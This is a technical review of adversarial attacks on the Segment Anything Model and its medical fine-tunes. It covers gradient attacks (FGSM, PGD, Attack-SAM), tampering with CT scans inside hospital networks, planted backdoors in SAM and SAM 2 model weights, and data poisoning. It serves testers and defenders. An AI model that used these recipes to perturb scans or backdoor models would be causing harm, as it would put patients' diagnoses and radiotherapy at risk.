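# Adversarial Attacks on the Segment Anything Model and Its Medical Versions

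## How promptable segmentation models work and how their failures are measured

Image segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to a given object. In medicine the object is usually an organ or a tumour, and doctors use the outline to measure a tumour's volume or to plan surgery and radiotherapy. In *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, Qamar (2026) estimates that drawing these outlines by hand takes thirty minutes to several hours for one CT scan. Until 2023, the software that automated part of this work was mostly neural networks, each trained for one organ or one disease.

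A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt, such as a click on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask that marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. Meta released the best-known one, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), in April 2023, and research groups soon retrained it on medical images. These models share a weakness with other neural networks. An attacker can compute a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model return a wrong or empty mask instead of a good one.

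### One CT slice and one box

A user might want to outline the right kidney in an abdominal CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels. A CT scanner records brightness in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000. Soft tissue occupies only a small part of that scale, so software first narrows the range. Feng (2023), in *Cheap Lunch for Medical Image Segmentation by Fine-tuning SAM on Few Exemplars*, clipped abdominal scans to the window from −125 to 275 HU and rescaled the result to numbers between 0 and 1. SAM learned from colour photographs, so the software then copies these grey values into all three colour channels.

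In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) built SAM from three parts. The image encoder is a large transformer, a type of network in which every region of the image can influence the representation of every other region. It takes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, so the software enlarges the CT slice to that size. It outputs the image embedding, a 64 × 64 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Each cell corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels of the original slice.

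The small prompt encoder turns the user's box into two vectors of 256 numbers, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right. Each vector is the sum of a code for the corner's position and a learned code for which corner it is. A click becomes a single vector with a learned code for "inside the object" or "outside the object". A rough mask passes through a few layers of filters, and the model adds the result to the image embedding.

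The mask decoder is a two-layer transformer that combines the image embedding with the prompt vectors. It passes information from the embedding to the vectors and then back, so the embedding grid also encodes where the user pointed. The decoder enlarges the grid fourfold on each side, to 256 × 256, and computes a score for every position. Positions with a score above 0 count as kidney, and the software resizes the result to match the slice. If no score is above 0, the mask is empty, which can happen even though Mintun and colleagues trained SAM to return a sensible mask for any prompt.

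One prompt can fit several objects. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns three candidate masks for a single prompt, typically a whole, a part and a subpart. It also estimates how well each mask overlaps the true object, and software usually keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. The estimate is a poor way to detect a bad mask because the same decoder produces both from the same embedding, and whatever damages the mask may well damage the estimate too.

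Written as a formula, with x for the slice and p for the prompt, the whole procedure is

mask = D(E(x), P(p))

where E is the image encoder, P the prompt encoder and D the mask decoder. The model computes E(x) once and reuses it for every prompt on that slice. This makes SAM pleasant to use, because the decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computing power and answers a new click in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. It also means that a change to the slice reaches the mask only through E(x). If the embedding is bad, a second box or five more clicks will meet the same bad embedding.

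The type of prompt affects SAM's mask even when the scan has not been attacked. *Segment Anything in Medical Images* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2023) tested SAM's public demo on an abdominal CT slice. One click at the centre of the right kidney gave a mask of the entire abdomen. A second click, marking background, shrank the mask to the liver and kidney, and a third, on the liver, isolated the kidney. A box gave a reasonable kidney mask on the first attempt. This is only one slice, but it helps explain why most medical versions of SAM rely on boxes.

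### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 add

Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, extended the design to video. After each frame, a small memory encoder condenses the predicted mask and the frame's features into a memory. The model keeps these memories in a bank that holds the most recent frames and the frames on which the user gave a prompt. When the next frame arrives, a step called memory attention (A below) adjusts its embedding using the bank (M) before the decoder runs:

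mask for frame t = D(A(E(xₜ), M), P(p))

The user indicates an object once, and SAM 2 tracks its outline through the video. An object can disappear from a frame, for instance behind something else, so SAM 2, unlike SAM, has an output that estimates whether the object is visible. On a single image, the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM.

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, which SAM 2 can process as a video. A box drawn on one slice then produces a three-dimensional mask of an organ. However, each slice's prediction depends on earlier ones, so a wrong mask stored in the memory bank can cause errors in later slices.

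SAM 3 accepts words. In the system that Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe, the user types a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or draws a box around an example, and the model returns a separate mask for every matching object. A set of learned queries, each standing for one candidate object, searches the image. A separate presence token estimates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The final score of candidate i is a product:

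scoreᵢ = P(concept present) × P(candidate i matches, given that the concept is present)

If the presence score is 0.9 and a candidate's match score is 0.8, the candidate's final score is their product, 0.72. If the presence score drops to 0.05, no candidate can score above 0.05, however well it matches. A low presence score can therefore suppress every mask in the image, so it is the obvious thing to check when SAM 3 returns nothing for an organ that is clearly present.

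SAM 3 still takes clicks and boxes for one object at a time, as SAM 2 does, but a box can also mean "outline everything like this". Results from a test that puts a box around a liver lesion are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester records which meaning they used.

### Dice, IoU and Hausdorff distance

Suppose a radiologist's reference mask of the kidney covers 1,000 pixels, the model's mask covers 900, and 855 pixels lie in both. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas:

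Dice = 2 × 855 / (1,000 + 900) = 0.90

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the area that at least one of the masks covers:

IoU = 855 / (1,000 + 900 − 855) = 0.82

Dice and IoU both run from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100. For a single mask, each determines the other, since IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). IoU is lower than Dice except when both are 0 or 1, so comparing one paper's IoU with another paper's Dice makes the second model look better than it should.

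In the example, the model missed 145 kidney pixels and added 45 that are not kidney. Neither score depends on where those pixels lie. If the 45 extra pixels form a clump inside the liver, 60 pixels from the kidney, Dice is still 0.90. The Hausdorff distance does depend on location. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. It is a few pixels if all the errors lie along the kidney's border and about 60 if there is a clump in the liver. Some papers report the 95th percentile of these distances so that one stray pixel does not determine the result.

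When a model returns an empty mask for an organ that is present, the Dice score is 0, but the Hausdorff distance is undefined because the mask has no outline to measure from. Researchers who average the distances must either exclude these cases or assign them a penalty value. Excluding them is a poor way to measure failure because it improves a model's average each time the model returns nothing.

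### The medical versions

Unmodified SAM performed very unevenly on medical images. *LuGSAM* cites an early evaluation in which its IoU ranged from 0.1135 on a spine MRI dataset to 0.8650 on hip X-rays. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, attribute the difficulty to the images, which are often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional. Research groups responded by fine-tuning SAM, which means training it further on medical data.

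MedSAM, by Ma and colleagues, is the most influential medical version of SAM. It was trained on 1,570,263 image-mask pairs from ten types of imaging, according to *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs*. *MedicoSAM* (2025), which compares several ways of fine-tuning SAM, reports that MedSAM was trained with box prompts only, derived from the reference masks. Tests that prompt MedSAM with clicks therefore use a type of prompt it was not trained on.

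Accounts differ on which of MedSAM's weights changed from SAM's. Qamar describes the image encoder as mostly frozen, meaning that training left most of its weights as they were in SAM. But in the MedSAM paper, Ma and colleagues compared the two models' image embeddings and found more anatomical information in MedSAM's, so the encoder probably did change. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would settle the question. The answer matters because an attack computed on SAM is presumably more likely to work on MedSAM if the two models have the same encoder.

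SAMed, introduced in *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023), is a lighter adaptation of SAM that freezes the image encoder and adds small trainable bypasses to it. The bypasses use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. At SAMed's rank of 4, in a layer 768 numbers wide, BA has 6,144 adjustable numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. Zhang and Liu also retrained the mask decoder to output eight fixed abdominal organs and background without a prompt, so SAMed is no longer promptable, although most of its weights are still SAM's.

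On twelve test scans from Synapse, a public set of 30 abdominal CT scans, SAMed reached a mean Dice of 81.88, with 94.80 for the liver and 69.11 for the gallbladder. Retraining the decoder alone gave 67.95, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning depended on adapting the encoder. One measure is not enough to compare networks, since HiFormer had a lower Dice than SAMed (80.39) but a much better Hausdorff distance (14.70 against 20.64). *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists Synapse among the mainstream datasets, so many published scores are based on the same few patients.

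For whole scans, *SAMI3D-DW* (2026) distinguishes models that take prompts directly in three dimensions from models that pass an outline from slice to slice. *SAM-Med3D* (2023) describes a model of the first kind, which rebuilds SAM as a fully three-dimensional network, trained in two stages and prompted with a few clicks per scan. Qamar puts the training set at more than twenty thousand 3D images. The reported gain over SAM is 60.12% with one click per scan, but this comparison puts SAM at a disadvantage because it works on single slices and gets very little information from one click.

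*MedSAM2* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all of the smallest version of SAM 2.1 on more than 455,000 pairs of 3D images and masks, about 363,000 of them CT. The user draws a box on the middle slice of the target, and the model extends the mask slice by slice towards both ends. On held-out scans, the median Dice score was 88.84 for CT organs, 86.68 for CT lesions, 87.06 for MRI organs and 88.37 for MRI lesions. The lower quartile for CT lesions was 74.32, so a quarter of them scored below that even without an attack.

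*Medical SAM3* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned all of SAM 3's weights on 33 datasets, using only the name of the target as a text prompt. On ten held-out tests from the same sources, the mean Dice rose from 54.0 for unmodified SAM 3 to 77.0. On seven datasets from outside the training collection, it rose from 11.9 to 73.9. Scores on individual datasets ranged widely, from 40.8 on TN3K (ultrasound images) to 99.4 on PAPILA (eye photographs). None of the 17 tests uses CT, so these results give little indication of how well the model would outline a liver on a CT scan.

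Jiang and colleagues also object that researchers usually derive the test boxes from the reference masks, so the model already has the location and approximate extent of the target and only needs to refine the border. This applies to most of the box-based scores. In a clinic, a person or a detection program has to supply the box, and it will be less exact. The MedSAM2 figures are best read as what the model achieves with a nearly perfect prompt. They are also the baseline for any attack, since a drop to 0.60 is a larger loss from 0.89 than from 0.74.

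### Adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the image x that solves, at least approximately, the problem

max over |δ| ≤ ε of Loss(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f is the whole model with the prompt held fixed, and the loss increases as the two masks differ more. The condition |δ| ≤ ε means that no pixel may change by more than the budget ε, which papers usually write as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. On a CT slice, the budget corresponds to a change in HU that depends on the window. With a window from −125 to 275 HU, one level is about 1.6 HU, so a budget of 8/255 is about 12.5 HU. With a window 2,000 HU wide, the same budget would be about 63 HU. Without knowing the window, it is therefore hard to judge from the budget how visible the change is.

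The formula compares the attacked mask with the model's own clean mask, not with the reference outline. A model can score badly against the radiologist on a clean scan and still be stable in this sense, or score well and be unstable, so a test should report both comparisons. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a network of this size, so attack programs search for a good δ by repeatedly nudging the pixels in whichever direction raises the loss. The damage they find is a lower bound on the possible damage, and an attack may fail only because it searched badly.

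How well the search works depends on the attacker's access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to submit images and see the resulting masks. A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and applies it to the target in the hope that both fail in the same way.

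A good surrogate is easy to find for these models. Meta has published the weights of SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3, and MedSAM, SAMed, MedSAM2 and Medical SAM3 all started from one of them. A hospital that keeps its fine-tuned weights private can therefore still be running a model closely related to a public one. The degree of similarity varies. SAMed keeps the original encoder weights and adds to them, whereas fine-tuning changed all the weights of MedSAM2 and Medical SAM3. Attacks would therefore be expected to transfer better to SAMed, though only a measurement on the model in question can confirm this. A tester who has the weights can also run the white-box attack, which is normally the harsher test.

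## Deciding what to test against: ways a scan, a prompt or a model can be altered

A white-box attack, which uses the model's weights, is normally the harshest test but may not be the relevant one. A patient who submits an altered scan does not have the hospital's model weights, while an engineer who can replace the weights could leave the scan alone. A tester therefore has to work out who could alter the scan, the prompt or the model before choosing an attack.

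### From the scanner to the finished outline

The computer that controls a CT scanner saves the slices as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Besides pixels, these files include patient identifiers, timestamps, device identifiers and scanner settings, according to Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*. The computer sends the files to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that stores scans and supplies them to radiologists' workstations. If the hospital uses a segmentation model, another program fetches the scan from the PACS, prepares the slices and passes them to the model with a prompt. A clinician then corrects the mask and saves it.

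*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the places on this path where someone could tamper with a scan. An attacker who controls the archive can reach every scan, while one who controls a radiologist's computer can reach only the scans that pass through it. The attacker may well be an insider, since the paper cites a report that traced 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders. Scans also reach hospitals on discs that patients or outside doctors bring, and whoever prepares a disc has full control of its pixels without entering the hospital's network.

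An attacker can also alter the program that prepares the slices, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a liver lesion is 20 HU darker than the tissue around it. With a window from −125 to 275 HU, the difference is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. If someone widens the window to 2,000 HU, the difference shrinks to between 2 and 3 levels, and the model may miss the lesion. This attack takes one edit to a settings file, needs no computed perturbation, and looks exactly like an honest configuration mistake.

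Preparation also limits an attacker who alters the stored file. Clipping to the window removes any change to a pixel whose value stays outside the window, and the remaining perturbation must then survive enlargement to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Rounding to whole HU matters less, because it moves a value by at most 0.5 HU, a small fraction of a budget of 8/255. A test that adds the perturbation to the prepared image skips these steps, so it assumes an attacker who can alter data inside the preparation program. A tester should therefore record where the perturbation enters.

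The prompt comes from a person or a detection program. An attacker who controls that program can shift the box or, with SAM 3, change the phrase. Few would do so, because the same access probably lets them change the mask too. Misplaced prompts matter mainly because even careful people produce them every day.

A clinician who edits the outlines will easily notice an empty mask where the kidney should be and redraw it, so an attack that empties every mask mostly wastes staff time. A mask that cuts a few millimetres off one side of a tumour is more likely to go unnoticed, though many attacks aim for total failure because it is easy to score. But if software measures tumour volumes in thousands of research scans and nobody checks the outlines, an empty mask may be recorded as "no tumour".

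### What an attacker would gain

Mirsky and colleagues list motives that include money, revenge and politics. In their example of insurance fraud, someone takes out disability insurance, stages an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. In their example of extortion, the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Both schemes work by misleading the doctor who reads the scan. An attack on a segmentation model changes only an outline and the numbers that depend on it.

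*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and warns that algorithms could come to decide whether a drug trial has succeeded, with billions of dollars at stake. Drug trials look like the most plausible target for fraud against a segmentation model, because a trial that tracks tumour volume calculates its results directly from the masks, and a clinic or company that supplies the scans may want the tumours to appear to shrink. Radiotherapy planning is the obvious target for sabotage, because the outline helps to decide where the radiation goes.

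### Tampering inside hospital networks

CT-GAN, from 2019, is still the standard demonstration that someone can alter scans inside a hospital, although it did not involve segmentation. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generative network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, uses one of the networks to fill in the middle, matches the scan's noise and pastes the cube back.

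Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Thirty of the scans had added tumours and thirty had tumours removed. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with removed ones. A prize-winning cancer detection program made the same errors on all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with removed ones. In a further trial of 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack but still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's summary. Its results section gives 70% and 90%. These percentages are rough because each group had only five scans.

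Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reach the scans at a working hospital, with its permission. They placed a small device between a CT scanner and the archive and intercepted the scan of a medical dummy, which crossed the network unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice". DICOM files can carry a digital signature from the scanner, which would expose any later change to the pixels, including adversarial perturbations, but the team had never seen an archive use one.

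Many medical imaging archives can still be reached over the public internet. Trend Micro found 3,627 such servers in more than 100 countries, 1,189 of them in the United States, according to HIPAA Journal. *Your MRI is Online* (Rapid7, 2026) reports more than 30 in the UK. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues counted 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 archive servers with the same search engine that Trend Micro used, but the searches may have differed, so the numbers do not establish a trend. Counts like these can include decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. A stranger also may not be able to alter scans on every server that responds, and Rapid7 checked only that the systems responded.

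A PubMed search for papers from 2024 onward found no documented case of an adversarial perturbation in clinical use, but it did not cover news reports or incident databases. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article on deepfakes aimed at clinicians, describes a hypothetical breached archive with 47 synthetic images. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because clinicians regularly see bad masks and few would have reason to suspect that altered pixels caused one.

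### Why not edit the scan or the outline directly?

Anyone who can change a scan's pixels could erase the tumour or paste one in, and anyone with access to the saved outline of the tumour could move it. Editing the outline requires no machine learning and gives exactly the shape the attacker wants, which raises the question of why an attacker would compute a perturbation instead.

One argument for testing against perturbations is that people don't notice them, whereas they often notice crude edits. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. However, radiologists missed almost every tumour that CT-GAN generated, so perturbations are no longer the only alterations that can go unnoticed. And although a clinician may not notice that a scan has been altered, the wrong outline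 is still visible on the screen.

Perturbing a scan hides tampering better than editing the outline in one respect. If someone becomes suspicious and reruns the model on the same scan, an edited outline will not reappear, but a perturbed scan will give the same wrong mask again, so the error looks like the model's fault.

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation in advance. CT-GAN also ran automatically and took milliseconds, so the advantage over a direct edit is small for someone inside the network, but it is much larger for someone outside. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* notes that such attacks let end users manipulate a model's output without influencing its training or gaining access to the deployed model. A patient who brings a scan on disc, or a clinic that sends scans to a trial's central laboratory, has no access to the saved outline. They can still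 fake the anatomy in the scan, but a fake tumour has to fool every person who reads it, while a perturbation only has to fool the model.

The remaining answer is that attacking SAM takes little effort. Its weights are public, and *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) explains that attackers turned to its image encoder because models built on SAM inherit it and attacking it requires no knowledge of the user's prompt. This answers the objection only weakly, since moving an outline takes no effort.

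The objection seems right about insiders who can write to the archive, but much weaker about people who submit scans to someone else's system. For a hospital that accepts outside scans, the most realistic test is probably to compute a perturbation on a public model and add it to the DICOM file before preparation. The white-box test is still worth running because it shows how badly the real model could fail if the attacker's surrogate were very close to it.

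### Scans that their owners alter on purpose

Some people perturb scans to protect data rather than to harm patients. Hospitals and research groups publish scans under licences that often forbid training commercial models on them, but a licence cannot stop someone from downloading the scans. In *VoxShield* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the data owner adds faint noise to each scan before release, so that a model trained on the scans learns the noise instead of the anatomy.

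The method exploits the fact that three-dimensional networks rely on organs changing smoothly from one slice to the next. Liu and colleagues trained a noise generator to maximise both the difference in noise texture between neighbouring slices and the disturbance to a surrogate network's output. No voxel changes by more than 4/255. A 3D U-Net, a standard medical segmentation network, reached a Dice score of 80.0 on brain MRI and 88.6 on abdominal CT when it trained on clean scans. When it trained on scans with the noise added, it scored almost 0 and 6.8 on clean test scans. Three other types of network trained on the altered abdominal scans scored between 3.1 and 10.8. Without the slice-to-slice term, the U-Net's abdominal score rose to 32.9, so that term adds considerably to the noise's effect.

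None of these networks is promptable. A medical version that starts from SAM's weights already has useful features before it sees the protected scans, so the protection might affect it less. This needs checking, because research groups build their medical versions largely from public collections.

A developer could miss the problem by testing on held-out scans from the same download, because those scans would carry the noise too and the model might score well on them for the wrong reason. Testing on scans from a different hospital would probably reveal the problem.

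### Model files with a planted backdoor

Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model can do more damage than someone who alters one scan, because every hospital that downloads the file receives the same flaw. A backdoor is behaviour that the publisher trains into the model and that appears only when the image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. The usual way to plant one is to mix two kinds of training example:

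minimise over θ: Σ Loss(f(x, p), y) + Σ Loss(f(T(x), p), y\*)

The model f has weights θ. The first sum runs over clean images x with prompts p and correct masks y. The second runs over poisoned images, where T adds the trigger and y\* is the mask the attacker wants, such as an empty one. After training, the model does well on ordinary validation sets because they contain no triggers.

In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in SAM. They froze the original encoder weights, added small adapters, and trained the adapters and decoder on photographs of camouflaged animals and objects. In 10% of the training images, they placed a Hello Kitty-style icon, 15% of the image's width and height, in the lower right corner and replaced the correct mask with a mask of the icon.

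On clean test images, the altered adapter performed almost as well as an ordinary one. Its structure score, on which 1 is a perfect match, was 0.83 against 0.85, and its mean pixel error was 0.06 against 0.05. On images with the icon, scored against the attacker's mask, its structure score was 0.92 and its mean pixel error 0.01. An icon that always sits in the same corner is easy to outline, and a radiologist would notice a cartoon cat on a CT slice. The method of distribution still applies to medical models, because many medical versions of SAM are small add-ons of this sort, which a group with modest computing power can make and share.

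The same method failed on SAM 2. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of SAM 2's training data with standard triggers and got an empty mask on fewer than 5% of triggered frames. They attribute this to the prompt, which already points the decoder at the object, so clean and triggered frames affect training in much the same way. Guan and colleagues do not mention user prompts. If they used none, that may explain why the simple method worked for them.

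Zhang, Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. They first trained only the image encoder, pulling the embeddings of triggered frames towards the embedding of one fixed image while holding clean embeddings in place. They then trained only the decoder to turn triggered embeddings into an empty mask, whatever the prompt. With the best trigger, the model returned an empty mask on 95.3% of triggered frames after a click, 94.1% after a box, and 66.1% when the user supplied the correct mask for the first frame. When only the decoder was trained, the rate after a click was just 3.9%, so the backdoor depends on training the encoder.

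The backdoored model performed worse on clean videos than a cleanly trained SAM 2. With box prompts, its mean IoU was 0.846 against 0.902, and its combined score for overlap and border accuracy was 0.583 against 0.729. A buyer who compares the two models on the same images could notice the drop. The team also planted the backdoor in two medical models, BioSAM2 and one they call MedSAM2, which has a self-sorting memory and is therefore apparently different from the MedSAM2 of Ma, Yang and colleagues. The tests used ordinary videos, so they do not establish that the trigger would work on scans.

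An attacker may not even need to publish a model. In Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, the attacker only slips poisoned images into the training data and has no access to the victim's model. The attacker trains a surrogate and uses it to search for the most effective trigger, varying its shape, size, position, number and intensity. The study mainly concerns driving scenes, but it includes an attack on SAM with three variants:

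- distorting the mask, with a success rate of 0.9134
- erasing the mask, with 0.9082
- adding a false mask where there is no object, with 0.9166

The attack targeted the smallest version of SAM 2 and used 2,187 photographs of chemical experiments, mostly liquids and solids in glass vessels. The success rates are high, but the study gives no clean scores for SAM, so it is unclear whether the backdoored model would have passed an ordinary check. The rates also can't be compared with the 95.3% above, because Zhang, Tian and colleagues count the share of targeted pixels that change as intended, whereas the video study counts frames with an entirely empty mask.

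In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless backdoor in SAM, MedSAM and three other networks so that the owner could later prove a copy was stolen. The trigger shifts the model's pixel probabilities without pushing them over the threshold. For example, a background pixel might go from 0.02 to 0.2 and still count as background at a threshold of 0.5. An analysis of the shifted probabilities then reveals a scannable code. On heart MRI, eye photographs, heart ultrasound and colonoscopy images, SAM showed the mark in more than 95% of triggered cases and lost less than 1% in Dice. An attacker could presumably use the same method to hide a harmful backdoor.

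Yu and colleagues also point out that medical images naturally contain dark borders, overlaid text and other artefacts that resemble common triggers. A backdoored model could therefore fail on a scan that nobody has tampered with, and a clinician may not suspect a trigger that looks like an ordinary marking.

Two other studies are often mentioned here, but they attack medical classifiers, which assign a label to an image, rather than segmentation models. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, hid a backdoor in learned prompts, which in these models are strings of numbers attached to the text input rather than clicks or boxes. Poisoning eight of 288 images gave a success rate above 90% on one set of tissue images. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, found that such a prompt can carry its backdoor to a different medical model, though unevenly. Their attacker is either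 a service provider that tunes prompts for hospitals or someone who posts prompts in a public repository. Both roles exist for segmentation models too, but the success rates don't show how well the attacks would work on those models.

Removing a backdoor is difficult. On driving scenes, Zhang, Tian and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on clean data equal to 10% of the training set, which cut the success rate for erasing cars from 0.943 to 0.529. Pruning the least active channels left it at 0.934. Three methods for detecting triggered images did little better than guessing in most cases. The five defences in the video study were also largely ineffective.

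A hospital is better off avoiding backdoored models in the first place. It can download weights only from the original developer and check that the file matches the published checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps do not help if the developer trained on poisoned data. A tester can also compare the model with its public parent on clean scans, and stamp ordinary markings such as side labels and dark borders onto scans to see whether the mask changes. Finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the number of possible triggers is enormous. A backdoor attack on one patient is less likely than a perturbed scan from outside, because the attacker usually has to get both the model into the hospital and the trigger into the scan.

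| Threat | Access the attacker needs | Target | Section that tests for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for one scan | Can alter or submit the scan; has the model's weights | Scan pixels | Testing a model against a perturbation made for one image |
| One perturbation for many scans and prompts | Can alter or submit scans; prepares the change in advance | Scan pixels | Testing a model against one perturbation made for many images and prompts |
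| Perturbation computed on open SAM | Can submit a scan; has only public weights | Fine-tuned medical model | Testing medical versions of the model on CT and MRI scans |
| Misplaced box or click | None, or control of the program that draws the box | Prompt | Measuring failures that need no attacker |
| Wrong window or degraded image | None, or control of the preparation program | Prepared image | Measuring failures that need no attacker |
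| Noise against unauthorised training | Owns the scans before release | Training data | None later; test on clean scans from another source |
| Backdoor | Publishes the model or poisons its training data; can usually place the trigger in a scan | Model weights | None later; check the file's origin and compare with the parent model |
| Direct edit of scan or outline | Can write to the archive or the saved outline | Scan or outline | None, since the model is not at fault; signatures can expose altered scans |

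## Testing a model against a perturbation made for one image

A white-box test on a single scan can easily make a fragile model look safe, because a search that stops early or targets the wrong part of the model finds perturbations that do little damage. Most published results for SAM date from 2023 and 2024. They are mainly of historical interest, because several attacks that ruined SAM's masks have done much less to SAM 2 and SAM 3, but testers still use the same search methods.

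### One large step or many small ones

Both standard methods use the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel showing how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attack program computes the gradient by running the model on the image and then working backwards from the loss to the pixels.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient at the clean image x, and sign(g) is +1 where brightening a pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. Every pixel moves by the full budget ε, regardless of the gradient's size, because the budget limits each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by leaving some unused.

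Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its clean value, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
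5. Return to line 2 until the steps run out.

A toy example shows why the repetition helps. Suppose that three pixels with brightness 100, 120 and 60 determine the score of one position in the mask, which counts as kidney if the score is above 0. If a, b and c are the changes to the three pixels in brightness levels, let

score = 3.1 + 0.3a − 0.2b + 0.1(c − 3)²

The clean score is 4.0. The attacker wants to lower it, with a budget of 8 levels and, for PGD, steps of 2 levels.

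| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 120 | 60 | 4.0 |
| FGSM, one step of 8 | 92 | 128 | 68 | 1.6 |
| PGD, step 1 | 98 | 122 | 62 | 2.2 |
| PGD, step 2 | 96 | 124 | 64 | 1.2 |
| PGD, step 3 | 94 | 126 | 62 | 0.2 |
| PGD, step 4 | 92 | 128 | 64 | −0.8 |
| PGD, step 5 | 92 | 128 | 62 | −0.8 |

The gradient at the clean image points towards a brighter third pixel, so FGSM brightens it by all 8 levels. But the score falls only until c = 3 and then rises, so FGSM overshoots and the position stays in the mask. PGD reverses direction after 4 levels, and the position drops out of the mask at the fourth step. The fifth step would move the first two pixels to 90 and 130, past the limit, so line 4 clips them back to it.

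### Removing the mask for one known prompt

A few weeks after Meta released SAM, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, used both methods to make its masks disappear. They clicked on an object in a photograph, noted SAM's mask, and then searched for a perturbation that lowered this loss:

loss = average over pixels of (max(score, −10) + 10)²

Background pixels usually score around −10, so the attack aims to make the object's pixels score like background. The max in the formula keeps pixels that already score below −10 from adding to the loss. Without it, the search would push a pixel at −15 back up.

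The team set the perturbation budget at 8/255 and measured the IoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack, so an IoU of 1 means the attack had no effect. FGSM lowered the IoU to 0.48, and ten PGD steps of 2/255 lowered it to 0.049. The same ten steps without the max in the loss lowered it only to 0.16, about three times as high.

With other versions of the loss, Zhang and colleagues could also choose which mask SAM returned. They enlarged one mask until a single click selected the entire photograph, moved and flipped others, and made SAM return a cow's outline for a click on a dog. These are single examples without scores, and some of the forced masks had stray specks or kept part of the original object. Forced masks still matter more for a hospital than empty ones, because they are harder to spot.

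All of this assumed that the attacker knew where the user would click. When the team attacked one click and then clicked somewhere else, the IoU was 0.42 instead of 0.049. They attribute this to SAM outlining whatever lies near the click, which makes the search concentrate its damage there. Attacking 100 clicks at once lowered the IoU at unseen clicks to 0.12, and attacking 400 lowered it to 0.097. The team also computed a perturbation on a network trained to label photographs and gave the altered image to SAM. Some masks vanished, but many remained.

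Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, ran a much larger test. They used 11,186 photographs from SA-1B, the collection on which Meta trained SAM, and 200 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. They clicked once inside a randomly chosen reference mask and attacked with five perturbation budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They used FGSM, PGD and two methods related to PGD, running each of the three iterative methods for ten steps of 1/255.

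On the SA-1B photographs, the IoU for the clicked object was 0.911 without an attack. At 8/255, FGSM reduced it to 0.651 and PGD to 0.235. SegPGD, a version of PGD designed for segmentation models, was less effective than PGD and reduced it to 0.347. These figures slightly overstate SAM's performance because the model returned several candidate masks for each click and the team scored whichever was closest to the reference, which nobody can do in a clinic.

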